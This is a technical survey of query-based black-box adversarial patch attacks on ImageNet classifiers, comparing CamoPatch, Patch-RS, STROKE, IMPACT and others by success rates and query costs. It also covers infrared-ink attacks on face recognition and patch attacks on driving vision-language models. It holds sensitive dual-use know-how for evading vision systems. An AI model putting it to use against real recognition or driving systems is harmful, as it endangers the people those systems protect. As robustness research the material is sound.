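In an untargeted attack, the search therefore lowers the margin loss until it becomes negative. It then lowers $D$ and rejects any change to the circles that would restore the correct label. The margin can rise again during this stage, say from −0.8 to −0.1, as long as it stays below zero. Williams and Li describe the same order in slides about the attack, where the search first looks for a position and pattern that fool the classifier, and the circles then come to approximate the area beneath them.

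Unlike adding the two goals together in one loss, this order doesn't require the attacker to decide how much extra visibility a given drop in the margin is worth. It also uses no queries on camouflage while the patch still fails. But the search may settle on a pattern or place that fools the classifier but is hard to disguise.

The camouflage stage works because the circles can take any colour. Williams and Li modified Patch-RS to reduce $D$ as well, but its corner colours limited the reduction. On VGG-16, they report an average distance of 0.42 for the modified Patch-RS and 0.09 for CamoPatch.

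Every attack ran to the end of its 10,000 queries, whether or not it had already succeeded. CamoPatch fooled the classifier on about nine in ten of the images that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had classified correctly, but the 10,000 figure doesn't show how many queries it needed to do so. An attacker who doesn't care about camouflage can stop at the first wrong label.

### Accepting a worse position

Every fifth query tests a new position. In a run of 10,000 queries, one tests the starting patch, 1,999 test new positions, and 8,000 test changes to the circles. Each new position is drawn uniformly at random from the 34,225 possible ones, whereas Patch-RS shifts the patch from its current position.

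CamoPatch can also accept a position that raises the loss. If both the old and the new position fool the classifier, the attacker keeps the one with the smaller $D$. Otherwise, an improvement always counts, and a position that raises the loss by $d$ at query $k$ still has a chance of

$$P=\exp\left(-\frac{d}{t/k}\right),\qquad t=300$$

This is simulated annealing, a method that allows many harmful steps at first and fewer later, so that the search can leave a local minimum. The quantity $t/k$ is the temperature. For $d=0.5$, it is 3 at query 100, and the chance is $e^{-0.5/3}\approx0.85$. At query 5,000 the temperature has fallen to 0.06, and the chance is about 0.0002. The size of $d$ matters just as much:

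| Rise in loss, $d$ | Query 100 | Query 1,000 | Query 5,000 | Query 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.00000006 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The temperature $t/k$ halves each time the number of queries doubles, which is slower than the exponential decrease Williams and Li describe. For a fixed $d$, the chance of accepting the position does fall exponentially with the number of queries.

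During the first hundred queries, CamoPatch accepts nearly every move of the patch unless the loss rises by several points. The patch therefore moves around the image while the circles adapt to each position. This helps the attack avoid the problem described for Patch-RS, where a new position needs slightly different pixels before it lowers the loss. After a harmful move, CamoPatch has four queries to adapt the circles before it tests the next position. Williams and Li compared this acceptance rule with plain random search and found that it helped mainly against hardened classifiers.

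How long the search keeps accepting changes that raise the loss depends on the loss's units. A margin between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so a rise of 0.5 is large, and most rises will be much smaller. The table shows that the attack would still accept a rise of 0.05 nearly one time in five at the very end. With logits, rises of several points may be common, and the search would stop accepting most of them within a few hundred queries. An attacker who switches between probabilities and logits should therefore choose $t$ again.

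The rule, as written in the paper, can also undo a success. If the patch fools the classifier in its current position but not in the new one, the annealing rule determines whether it moves. Near the decision boundary, the margin might rise only from −0.02 to 0.03, an increase small enough for the attack to accept even late in the run. Saving the best image so far preserves the success and requires no queries.

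### What a population costs

The attacks described above divide the same budget very differently:

| Attack | Candidates queried per generation | Generations in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 400 | 25 |
| GenAttack | 6 | about 1,670 |
| CamoPatch | 1 | nearly 10,000 |

With 400 candidates per generation, the search uses the first generation only to score the random starting population, which leaves 24 generations to improve it. A single-parent search makes 9,999 decisions in sequence, and each can build on all the previous ones.

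The total number of comparisons is about the same, since differential evolution compares 400 pairs per generation, or 9,600 pairs in 24 generations. But no candidate can be the result of more than 24 successive improvements. Twenty-four improvements are enough to place and colour one pixel on a small image. They are probably far too few for a patch with hundreds of colours, where most successful changes lower the loss only slightly.

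Alzantot and colleagues measured this trade-off on 20 images. With larger populations, GenAttack needed fewer generations but more queries, so they chose a population of six as a compromise. They note that a genetic algorithm would normally need a large population to explore a search space as large as that of ImageNet images. Because that would have required too many queries, they reduced the size of the search space instead.

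One benefit of the extra queries is that a population can hold patches in several places and improve all of them before the attacker settles on one, whereas Patch-RS gives up its current position as soon as it accepts another. Su and colleagues expected this variety to make differential evolution less prone to local minima, but their experiments don't compare it with a greedy search.

Another benefit is speed. The candidates in a generation are independent, so the attacker can submit them together. If a service takes one second to answer and can score 400 images at once, differential evolution can make 10,000 queries in 25 seconds. A single-parent search has to wait for each answer before it proposes the next candidate, so the same number of queries takes almost three hours. Submitting candidates together doesn't help if the service charges per image or limits how many images a user may submit.

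### Learning from the whole population

A population can also give information about the loss that no single comparison provides. Natural evolution strategies (NES) are an exception to the rule that evolutionary methods ignore the slope. They estimate it from pairs of opposite steps, like the version of LOAP that works without the weights. For $n$ random directions $u_i$ and a step size $\sigma$, the estimate is

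$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(z+\sigma u_i)-L(z-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The attacker then moves the patch a short way in the direction opposite to $\hat g$. The population here is a set of test points that the attacker discards after each step.

NES is still a common way to tune patches against systems other than image classifiers. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses it on models that interpret road scenes for self-driving cars. Each step tests 20 directions both ways, which takes 40 queries, so 150 steps take about 6,000 queries per patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* also updates pixels with NES but chooses the patch's location by a separate method. It enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

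CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns which parameters are worth changing together. For instance, if a circle tends to be both larger and brighter in successful candidates, later candidates will increase or decrease its size and brightness together. The method stores these relationships in a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which means 490,000 entries for CamoPatch's 700 numbers, or 23 million if the same patch's 4,800 colour values are tuned directly. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) calls CMA-ES "catastrophically slow in high dimension" because of the calculations on this matrix. These calculations add computing time but not queries, so they are less of a problem for an attacker who has a fast computer but can make few queries.

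The same paper pairs the (1+1) evolution strategy with the one-fifth rule, which adapts the search with much less computation. The attacker increases the step size when more than one in five offspring succeed and reduces it when fewer do. CamoPatch could use this rule instead of a constant $\sigma$, because small steps should become more useful as the patch improves.

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) compares the (1+1) strategy, NES and CMA-ES on ImageNet. Each found untargeted attacks for most images, but on ResNet-50 only CMA-ES found good attacks when the noise had to be very faint. This suggests that what CMA-ES learns from its population helps on hard problems and that a single parent is enough for easier ones. The study added noise to whole images, so it is only indirect evidence about patches.

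### Infrared ink and the shortage of direct tests

Population methods look most promising when a patch has few parameters. For example, in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked near-infrared (NIR) face recognition, which lights a face with infrared lamps and compares the picture with stored photographs. They painted skin with a transparent ink that absorbs infrared light, so people see nothing unusual but dark spots appear in the camera's image.

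The ink's colour is fixed, so only the shapes and positions of the four spots need optimizing. Each spot has two coordinates for its centre and eight distances from the centre to points on its outline, which makes 40 numbers in total. A smooth curve joins the eight points. Differential evolution tunes all 40 numbers together, using the system's confidence score for each identity. With a population of 40 and a limit of 200 generations, it makes at most about 8,000 queries.

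Xie and colleagues tested simulated ink on four recognition models and three collections of faces. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the attack prevented correct recognition in 79% of cases and made the system report a chosen other person in 52%. (The text of the paper gives 65.45% for preventing recognition, but this is the average over both kinds of attack.)

They also tested whether shape and position need to change together. On one of the collections, the joint search had an average success rate of 83%. The rate fell to 17% when they put the spots in random positions and optimized only the shapes, and to 20% when they kept the positions from the joint search but replaced the shapes with circles, squares and other simple forms. This is good evidence that shape and position depend on each other. However, the 20% figure understates what a search over position alone could achieve, because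 the researchers didn't look for new positions that suited the simple shapes.

The attack succeeded in 82% of video frames on average when tested with real ink on volunteers' faces. Randomly placed ink succeeded in 46%, so some of the effect came just from covering skin.

*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm with a small search space. The attack adds artificial wrinkles to an image and tunes a few numbers that describe them, rather than the pixels of a patch.

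Few published attacks seem to use a genetic algorithm or differential evolution to tune both the pixels and the position of a patch from an ImageNet classifier's scores. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* discusses two earlier methods that optimized both together, but both needed the model's gradients. When Williams and Li reviewed evolutionary attacks in 2023, the only earlier patch attack they described was DevoPatch, from *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*. DevoPatch attacks image classifiers using only their predicted labels, not their scores. It copies the patch's pixels from a region of an image of another class, then uses differential evolution to adjust the region's coordinates, making the patch as small as possible while the classifier still gets the image wrong.

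## How many queries does it take to fool an ImageNet classifier?

Patch-RS fools a standard classifier on half of the images within about 430 queries, using an untargeted patch of 20 × 20 pixels. This figure comes from an experiment by Croce and colleagues, which is still the main reference point because later papers borrow much of its setup. The other half are much harder, and the attack still fails on some after all 10,000 queries. Making the classifier give one chosen wrong label usually takes tens of thousands of queries.

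### The Patch-RS experiment

Croce and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50. They ran the randomized attacks with five seeds, so each attack got five fresh sets of random choices. For untargeted attacks with a 20 × 20 patch and a budget of 10,000 queries, they report:

| Attack | VGG: success | Mean queries | Median queries | ResNet: success | Mean queries | Median queries |
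|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| Same position search, Square Attack for the pixels | 85.6% | 2,367 | 533 | 78.5% | 2,877 | 458 |
| Same position search, SignHunter for the pixels | 82.6% | 2,479 | 514 | 75.3% | 3,290 | 549 |
| LOAP with estimated gradients | 55.1% | 5,879 | 7,230 | 40.6% | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| TPA | 46.1% | 6,085 | 8,080 | 49.0% | 5,722 | 5,280 |
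| White-box LOAP | 98.3% | – | – | 82.2% | – | – |

SignHunter is another score-based attack that normally makes small changes to the whole image. TPA, the reinforcement-learning attack from *PatchAttack*, pastes in textures from a ready-made dictionary.

The three versions that use random search for the position perform similarly, and all do much better than TPA and LOAP with estimated gradients. Patch-RS leads the Square Attack version by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

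These success rates can't be shares of all 500 images, since 75.3% of 500 is 376.5. They evidently exclude images the network misclassified before the attack, as the paper states for its attacks on separate pixels. It reports those pixel results as percentages of both all images and the correctly classified ones. Comparing the two gives about 380 usable images for VGG and 390 for ResNet.

Patch-RS's success rate varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points on VGG and 1.4 on ResNet. These figures reflect only randomness in the search. With 390 images, the choice of images adds a standard error of about 2 points to the ResNet success rate, which is small compared with Patch-RS's lead over TPA but larger than its lead over the Square Attack version.

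### Why the mean is five times the median

The mean and median cover every attacked image, including those on which the attack failed. Each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the number the attacker used. On VGG, Patch-RS failed on 12.2% of images, and these failures account for 1,220 of the mean 2,160 queries. On ResNet, failures account for 2,050 of the mean 2,808.

The mean over successful attacks alone follows from this. If $s$ is the success rate, $N$ the budget, $\bar q$ the mean over all images and $\bar q_s$ the mean over successes, then

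$$\bar q = s\,\bar q_s + (1-s)N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar q_s=\frac{\bar q-(1-s)N}{s}$$

For VGG this gives $(2160-1220)/0.878\approx1{,}070$ queries, and for ResNet $(2808-2050)/0.795\approx950$.

The calculation assumes that every failure counts as exactly 10,000 queries and that the success rate and the mean cover the same images and runs. It also divides the five-seed averages instead of averaging the five seeds' quotients, which makes little difference because the results vary so little between seeds.

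The assumption about failures can be checked on a related attack that changes 50 separate pixels, because Croce and colleagues report its mean query count both over successes and over all images. On ResNet, that attack succeeded on 94.6% of images, with a mean of 686 queries over successes. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives an overall mean of 1,189, close to the 1,187 that the paper reports.

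Successful attacks take fewer queries on average against ResNet than against VGG, but this doesn't show that ResNet is easier to attack. Attacks on difficult images fail more often against ResNet, and the average excludes failures. The median query counts don't have this problem, and they are practically equal.

The median has a simple meaning here. As long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, the median is the number of queries by which it has fooled half of them. Together with the mean, it shows how unevenly the queries are spread:

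| Outcome for Patch-RS | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success within the median | 50% of images, at most 429 queries each | 50% of images, at most 438 queries each |
| Success after the median | 37.8%, averaging 1,900 to 2,500 queries | 29.5%, averaging 1,800 to 2,600 queries |
| Failure | 12.2%, 10,000 queries each | 20.5%, 10,000 queries each |

The ranges in the middle row come from the totals. On VGG, successful attacks use 940 queries per attacked image. The faster half accounts for between almost 0 and 215 of these, so the slower ones must account for the rest.

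An attacker who needs to fool one particular image has to plan for the slow cases, but one who can switch to another photograph can save queries by giving up early. Running every VGG attack to the end takes about 2,460 queries per fooled image (2,160 divided by 0.878), including those spent on failures. Stopping each attack at query 429 fools half of the images and takes fewer than 860 queries per success. The attacker would still use the schedule for a 10,000-query run, but stop early.

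The mean also depends on the query budget the researchers chose. If they had allowed 50,000 queries instead of 10,000 and the extra queries had fooled no more images, the VGG mean would have risen from 2,160 to about 7,040. The median would have stayed at 429, provided the attack followed the same schedule for the first 10,000 queries.

### The price of a chosen label

For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues drew a random target class for each image. They enlarged the patch to 40 × 40 pixels and raised the budget to 50,000 queries:

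| Attack | VGG: success | Mean queries | Median queries | ResNet: success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 | 14,407 | 55.6% | 30,290 | 34,775 |
| LOAP with estimated gradients | 23.9% | 44,134 | 50,000 | 18.4% | 45,370 | 50,000 |
| TPA | 5.1% | 29,934 | 34,000 | 6.0% | 31,690 | 34,667 |
| White-box LOAP | 99.4% | – | – | 94.8% | – | – |

Patch-RS's median query count for targeted attacks is 34 times its untargeted median on VGG and 79 times on ResNet, even though the targeted patch has four times the area. An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong classes scores higher than the true one. Often one of them scores close to it from the start, because a photograph of a terrier, for example, also resembles other terrier breeds. With a random target such as a digital clock, the patch has to raise the score of a class that starts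 near zero until it is higher than all the others.

On ResNet, the median is larger than the mean, the reverse of the untargeted case. Patch-RS succeeds on only 55.6% of the images, so the median falls among its slowest successes. It had succeeded on half of the images by query 34,775, and the remaining 15,000 or so queries added 5.6 percentage points. The same calculation as before gives a mean over successes of about 12,700 queries on VGG and 14,600 on ResNet.

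In targeted attacks on ResNet, white-box LOAP, which uses exact gradients, had a success rate 39 percentage points higher than Patch-RS. For at least that share of the images, a patch of the permitted size existed that random search didn't find in 50,000 queries. The gap for untargeted attacks on ResNet is under 3 points, so access to the weights helps much more when the attacker wants a particular label.

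TPA shows why a mean number of queries is useless without the success rate. In targeted attacks on VGG, its mean is about 14,000 queries lower than that of LOAP with estimated gradients, but it succeeded on 5.1% of images, compared with 23.9% for LOAP. TPA has a rule for giving up early, so some of its failures add less than the full budget to the mean, and the derivation above doesn't work for it.

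The comparison may also be slightly unfair to TPA. Its designers mainly used it to place several patches on one image, but Croce and colleagues allowed it only one. However, they got the settings for untargeted attacks from TPA's designers, and for targeted attacks they followed the released code but doubled the batch size to match the larger budget.

### Why estimated gradients lag behind

LOAP with estimated gradients uses 11 queries per step, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 909 steps, while Patch-RS can test almost 10,000 proposals. This partly explains LOAP's poor results, but it can't be the main reason, because white-box LOAP took only 1,000 steps and succeeded on 98.3% of the VGG images. The estimated-gradient version took nearly as many steps and succeeded on 55.1%. In the targeted test, it could take about 4,545 steps, over four times as many as white-box LOAP, but it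 succeeded on only 23.9% of images, compared with 99.4% for white-box LOAP.

The bigger problem is the direction of the steps. LOAP estimates a gradient with 1,200 components from five random directions. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{5/1200}\approx0.06$, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For a 40 × 40 patch, which has 4,800 colour values, it is about 0.03.

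LOAP improves on this by carrying each estimate into the next, so information accumulates over many steps, but the older measurements describe an earlier version of the patch. LOAP then uses only the sign of each component and moves every colour value by 0.02, including the many values whose estimated sign is little better than a random guess. Most of Patch-RS's proposals are also bad, but it discards the bad ones.

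Two smaller differences also favor the white-box version. It takes larger steps and tries shifting the patch in all four directions, while the version with estimated gradients tries only one random direction to save queries. Croce and colleagues tuned these settings for the best final success rate, so they don't seem to have chosen a weak comparison on purpose.

Taking more samples for each gradient would improve the estimates but leave fewer steps within the query limit. Williams and Li also adapted LOAP, using 50 samples for each gradient, so 10,000 queries allow at most 200 steps. Their version failed on 38% of images against VGG-16 and 48% against ResNet-50, even though its patches had four times the area of those in the untargeted test above.

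### CamoPatch against Patch-RS

Williams and Li compared CamoPatch with Patch-RS and four other attacks on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The last is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares, here 16 × 16 pixels, and learns how much each square should influence the others. For each classifier, they took 1,000 images that it had labelled correctly and gave every attack a 40 × 40 patch and 10,000 queries. They repeated each attack ten times with different seeds.

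The numbers below are the after-attack accuracies for untargeted attacks, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 9.7% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Patch-RS | 6.8% | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| Single-colour rectangles (Fawzi and Frossard) | 32.2% | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| Adv-watermark | 32.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| LOAP with estimated gradients | 38.0% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
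| TPA | 47.1% | 39.0% | 38.1% |

CamoPatch clearly beats Patch-RS on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, leaving 6 and 11 percentage points fewer images correctly classified. On ViT-B/16, it fails on fewer than half as many images. This is a good result for an attack that also has to hide its patch, and it suggests that Patch-RS's restriction to corner colours and its greedy position search make it less effective on some networks. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, because CamoPatch changes both.

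On VGG-16, Patch-RS has the better average by 2.9 percentage points. Williams and Li call this difference statistically insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with the variances they report across the ten runs, 0.03 for CamoPatch and 0.04 for Patch-RS. If these are in squared percentage points, a typical run landed within about 0.2 points of its attack's average, and the gap between the attacks would be far larger than the variation between runs. It seems safer to read the VGG-16 result as a modest win for Patch-RS.

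The plain rectangles carry no pattern, yet they fooled the classifiers on 67% to 72% of images once the attacker had optimized their shape and position. Much of the effect of a patch this large therefore comes from covering the right part of the picture. Both TPA and LOAP with estimated gradients did worse than the rectangles on all three classifiers, so having more ways to change the patch didn't help them within 10,000 queries.

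Every attack used its whole query budget, so these figures can't be compared with Patch-RS's median of 429 queries to a first success, which was also measured with a much smaller patch.

### Newer attacks and newer classifiers

Two later papers use Patch-RS as a baseline and report lower query counts. IMPACT, by Yang and colleagues, uses an evolution strategy to refine the content of its irregular patches. STROKE, published by Gupta and colleagues in October 2026, covers parts of the image with thin, rotated rectangles of a single colour. It tries 25 random rectangles, keeps the best one and repeats until it has covered enough of the image. Then it tries to replace individual rectangles with better ones.

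Gupta and colleagues set the three attacks side by side on ImageNet. At a nominal 1% of the image and 10,000 queries, the untargeted success rates and mean queries are:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 88.2%, 1,990 queries | 92.4%, 1,562 queries | 86.2%, 2,175 queries |
| IMPACT | 90.0%, 1,518 queries | 94.6%, 1,310 queries | 88.4%, 1,652 queries |
| STROKE | 92.8%, 1,469 queries | 100%, 231 queries | 95.8%, 1,106 queries |

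The Patch-RS results broadly confirm the original experiment. Assuming the reported average also counts each failed attack as using the full query budget, successful attacks took a mean of about 920 queries on ResNet-50 and 870 on VGG-16, compared with 950 and 1,070 in Croce and colleagues' work. The newer success rates are higher, probably in part because the patch, at 1% of the image, covers about 500 pixels instead of 400.

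Only the STROKE row is new. Gupta and colleagues copied the Patch-RS and IMPACT figures from Yang and colleagues, and they warn that the conditions don't fully match. IMPACT's means need particular care. On ResNet-50, doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raises the mean by only 282, from 1,236 to 1,518. The 10% of images that still fail should add 500 by themselves, so the two means must come from separate runs or from a different way of counting.

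A rerun of all three attacks on ResNet-50 is more trustworthy. Here Gupta and colleagues used the same images, hardware and query accounting for each attack, with three seeds, a budget of 10,000 queries and a nominal 2% of the image. The last column applies the formula for the mean over successes:

| Attack | Success | Mean queries, all images | Mean queries, successes only | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
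| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | about 860 | 0.77 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | about 440 | 22.53 |
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | about 650 | 0.22 |

STROKE has the lowest overall mean query count only because it fails less often. When IMPACT succeeds, it uses about a third fewer queries. IMPACT takes much longer to run because of the calculations it does between queries. The extra time matters to a researcher testing thousands of images on a local graphics card, but much less to an attacker who waits for a remote service to answer and pays for each query.

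The newer attacks, IMPACT and STROKE, can't directly replace Patch-RS because both may spread their changes over several places. That freedom alone makes a classifier easier to fool. When Croce and colleagues let random search change any 150 pixels in the image, it fooled VGG and ResNet on every image, with medians of 25 and 49 queries. With 400 pixels in a single square, the medians were 429 for VGG and 438 for ResNet. Some of the advantage of IMPACT and STROKE over Patch-RS must therefore come from the easier task, but the published comparisons don't show how much.

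STROKE also limits the covered area only on average. It stops adding rectangles when the average coverage across the batch, including images it has already fooled, reaches the limit. If the limit is 2% and STROKE fools half of the images early with only 0.5% of their pixels covered, the other half can reach 3.5%, unless the attack first reaches its separate limit on the number of rectangles. The hardest images may therefore get more than the nominal area, whereas Patch-RS uses the same fixed area for every image.

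Targeted attacks have changed more. At a nominal 1% and 10,000 queries, the success rates are:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 10.8% | 16.6% | 9.2% |
| IMPACT | 38.4% | 27.6% | 30.6% |
| STROKE | 31.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% |

Patch-RS rarely succeeds under these conditions, which is consistent with the median of at least 14,407 queries it needed with a larger patch. STROKE succeeds on about 70% of images for two of the three networks, although IMPACT still does better on ResNet-50. The reservations about scattered changes and loose area control also apply here, but they are unlikely to fully explain a rise from 9% to 70%.

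Newer networks don't seem any safer. Gupta and colleagues ran untargeted STROKE attacks on four more classifiers, at a nominal 2% and with up to 10,000 queries. STROKE fooled DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2017, on every image after a mean of 180 queries. It fooled two transformers from 2021, Swin-B and DeiT-B, and a convolutional network from 2022, ConvNeXt-B, on 98.4% to 99.8% of images. The means for these three were between 592 and 780 queries, about the same as for the much older ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues didn't include CamoPatch in their comparison, so the number of queries it needs for a first success remains unknown.

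## How does patch size change the number of queries?

A larger patch usually fools the classifier in fewer queries. When Patch-RS could cover 2% of the image instead of 1%, its mean number of queries fell by 24% to 30%, mainly because it failed on fewer images. The larger patch could have increased the number of queries, because it gives the attacker more values to tune. A 40 × 40 patch has 4,800 colour values, compared with 1,200 for a 20 × 20 patch.

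### More values to tune, but less need to tune them well

Take again the idealized patch whose colour values each have one helpful setting, with half of them right at the start. The attacker switches one value per query and keeps the change if it helps. With $n$ values, the expected number of queries needed to correct $g$ of the wrong ones is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{g-1}\frac{n}{n/2-i}\;\approx\; n\ln\frac{n}{n-2g}$$

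Suppose the classifier errs once the attacker has corrected 500 values. The small patch starts with only 600 wrong values, so the attacker has to correct nearly all of them, which takes about 2,150 queries. The large patch starts with 2,400 wrong values, and correcting any 500 of them takes about 1,120 queries. But getting 90% of the values right would take about 1,930 queries for the small patch and 7,720 for the large one.

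A larger patch that works is therefore easier to find, even though the best possible one is harder to find. This assumes that the extra pixels matter about as much as the others, which they may not if a small patch already covers the important part of the object.

If the attacker can use any colour, the best large patch is also at least as good as the best small one. A 40 × 40 patch can contain any 20 × 20 patch and copy the photograph in its remaining pixels. Patch-RS can't make this copy because it uses only corner colours, so a larger patch could conceivably do worse on some images.

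A patch can also be too small for any number of queries to help. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) used gradients to look for a 6 × 6 patch at each of the 529 possible positions in images from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. It found a working patch for only 45% of the images. On those images, an average of 41 positions worked.

### Patch-RS at different sizes

Yang and colleagues tested Patch-RS at two patch sizes when they introduced IMPACT, and Gupta and colleagues reprint the results. Those for untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries are below. The means over successes come from the same formula as before.

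| Classifier | Patch area | Success | Mean queries, all images | Mean queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 88.2% | 1,990 | about 920 |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 93.6% | 1,408 | about 820 |
| VGG-16 | 1% | 92.4% | 1,562 | about 870 |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 94.4% | 1,191 | about 670 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 86.2% | 2,175 | about 920 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 91.8% | 1,524 | about 770 |

On ResNet-50, the larger patch lowers the mean by 582 queries, and 540 of these come from having fewer failures. Successful attacks get only 11% to 23% faster, depending on the network. This range probably understates the benefit, because the larger patch also succeeds on some difficult images where the smaller one always fails, and those attacks are likely to be slow.

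Unlike IMPACT's means, these are consistent across query budgets. On ResNet-50 with the 1% patch, for example, raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 should add between 590 and 880 queries to the mean, and it adds 630. When Gupta and colleagues reran the 2% attack on ResNet-50, the mean was slightly higher, at 1,557, but still well below the 1,990 for the smaller patch.

Patch size matters even more for targeted attacks. Within 10,000 queries, doubling the patch area raised the success rate from 10.8% to 20.0% on ResNet-50, from 16.6% to 30.8% on VGG-16 and from 9.2% to 17.8% on ViT-B/16.

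The only comparison across a larger change in area is between two separate experiments. Croce and colleagues reported untargeted success rates of 87.8% on VGG and 79.5% on ResNet with a 20 × 20 patch. Williams and Li ran Patch-RS with a 40 × 40 patch and the same budget, and their after-attack accuracies correspond to success rates of 93.2% on VGG and 84.1% on ResNet.

A gain of about 5 percentage points is modest for four times the area, but the experiments used different images and possibly different model weights. Croce and colleagues attacked VGG-16-BN, while Williams and Li list their network as VGG-16. The choice of images alone gives each difference a standard error of about 2 points. The results support the claim that larger patches succeed more often, but they are a poor measure of how much more often. They also don't show how many queries the larger patch saves, because Williams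 and Li let every attack use its full budget.

Comparing the untargeted and targeted results of Croce and colleagues does not isolate the effect of patch size. The targeted attack, which used a 40 × 40 patch, needed a far higher median number of queries, but it also had to produce one chosen label and used a different loss, query budget and step sizes.

In the same experiment, the white-box attack LOAP fooled ResNet-50 more often with larger patches. Its untargeted 20 × 20 patches caused a misclassification on 82.2% of images. Its targeted 40 × 40 patches produced the chosen wrong label on 94.8%, so they caused a misclassification on at least that share. The same comparison is inconclusive for Patch-RS, because its targeted success rate of 55.6% is lower than its untargeted rate with the smaller patch.

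### Fifty pixels anywhere or 400 in a square

The pixels in a square patch have to be next to each other. A comparison with $\ell_0$-RS, Croce and colleagues' attack on separate pixels, can show how much this restriction hinders Patch-RS. $\ell_0$-RS is named after the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the nonzero entries in a list, here the changed pixels.

The attack starts with $k$ random pixels and gives each a random colour, with every colour channel set to its minimum or maximum. At each step, it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, recolours the same number of new ones and keeps the exchange if the loss falls. In an untargeted attack, each exchange replaces about 15% of the $k$ pixels at first and 1.5% near the end.

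Croce and colleagues also tested a version that repaints a frame two pixels wide around the edge of the image. All four attacks in the table are untargeted, with 10,000 queries:

| Pixels the attacker may change | VGG: success | Median queries | ResNet: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anywhere | 97.6% | 88 | 94.6% | 150 |
| 150 anywhere | 100% | 25 | 100% | 49 |
| 400 in a square | 87.8% | 429 | 79.5% | 438 |
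| 1,776 in a frame | 90.2% | 763 | 94.0% | 588 |

(The paper gives 1,176 pixels for the frame, but a frame of this width on a 224 × 224 image has 1,776.)

The first two rows show the effect of size most clearly because they differ only in the number of pixels. Tripling the number of pixels cuts the median number of queries by about 70% on both networks.

The arrangement of the pixels matters even more. The attack on 50 free pixels changes an eighth as many pixels as the square patch, yet it has a higher success rate and needs far fewer queries. The frame has more than four times as many pixels as the square, but its median query count is higher on both networks. An attacker can put free pixels wherever the classifier is most sensitive, while a square also has to cover the pixels around them. The frame can't reach the middle of the picture, but it fools ResNet on many images where the square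 fails, so being at the edge isn't always a disadvantage.

These results also show that the number of possible attacks alone does not determine how fast a search is. Using only corner colours, there are about $10^{366}$ ways to place and paint a 20 × 20 patch and about $10^{578}$ ways to choose and paint 150 free pixels. The free-pixel search is much faster despite having far more possibilities, evidently because a much larger share of them fool the classifier.

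For targeted attacks, changing 150 free pixels succeeded on 98.2% of images on VGG and 95.6% on ResNet, compared with 72.7% and 55.6% for a 40 × 40 square of 1,600 pixels. The free-pixel attack was allowed 100,000 queries and the square attack 50,000, but the larger budget doesn't explain the advantage, because the free-pixel attack had already reached about 90% on VGG and 80% on ResNet after 20,000 queries.

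### The expected number of queries for a linear classifier

Croce and colleagues' proposition about linear classifiers helps explain why free pixels require few queries. The classifier has two classes and $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1. Flipping an input has a fixed effect on the score, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker may flip $k$ inputs and aims to find any $k$ of the best $m$.

At each step, the attacker drops one chosen input at random and tries an unchosen one instead. Suppose $i$ of the chosen inputs are already among the best $m$. The number rises to $i+1$ if the attacker drops one of the other $k-i$ and picks one of the $m-i$ good inputs not yet chosen. The chance of this is

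$$\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}$$

The number never falls, because replacing a good input with a worse one would raise the loss and the attacker would reject it. The average wait for each increase is 1 divided by its chance. Starting with no good inputs and adding up the waits gives the expected total:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{k\,(d-k)}{(k-i)(m-i)}$$

The earlier bound, $k(d-k)(\ln k+2)/(m-k)$, is larger than this sum but easier to calculate. The reasoning is much the same as in the coupon collector problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to complete a set of coupons. New coupons come quickly at first, but the last few take many draws.

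For ImageNet, $d=150{,}528$, and 50 pixels with three colour values each give $k=150$. The bound is about 16,000 queries if the best 10,000 values are good enough, and about 3,200 if the best 50,000 are. Once $m$ exceeds about 1,200, or 0.8% of all values, the bound is lower than the number of queries needed to measure every value separately. Finding the best 150 values with this method would take about 37 million queries.

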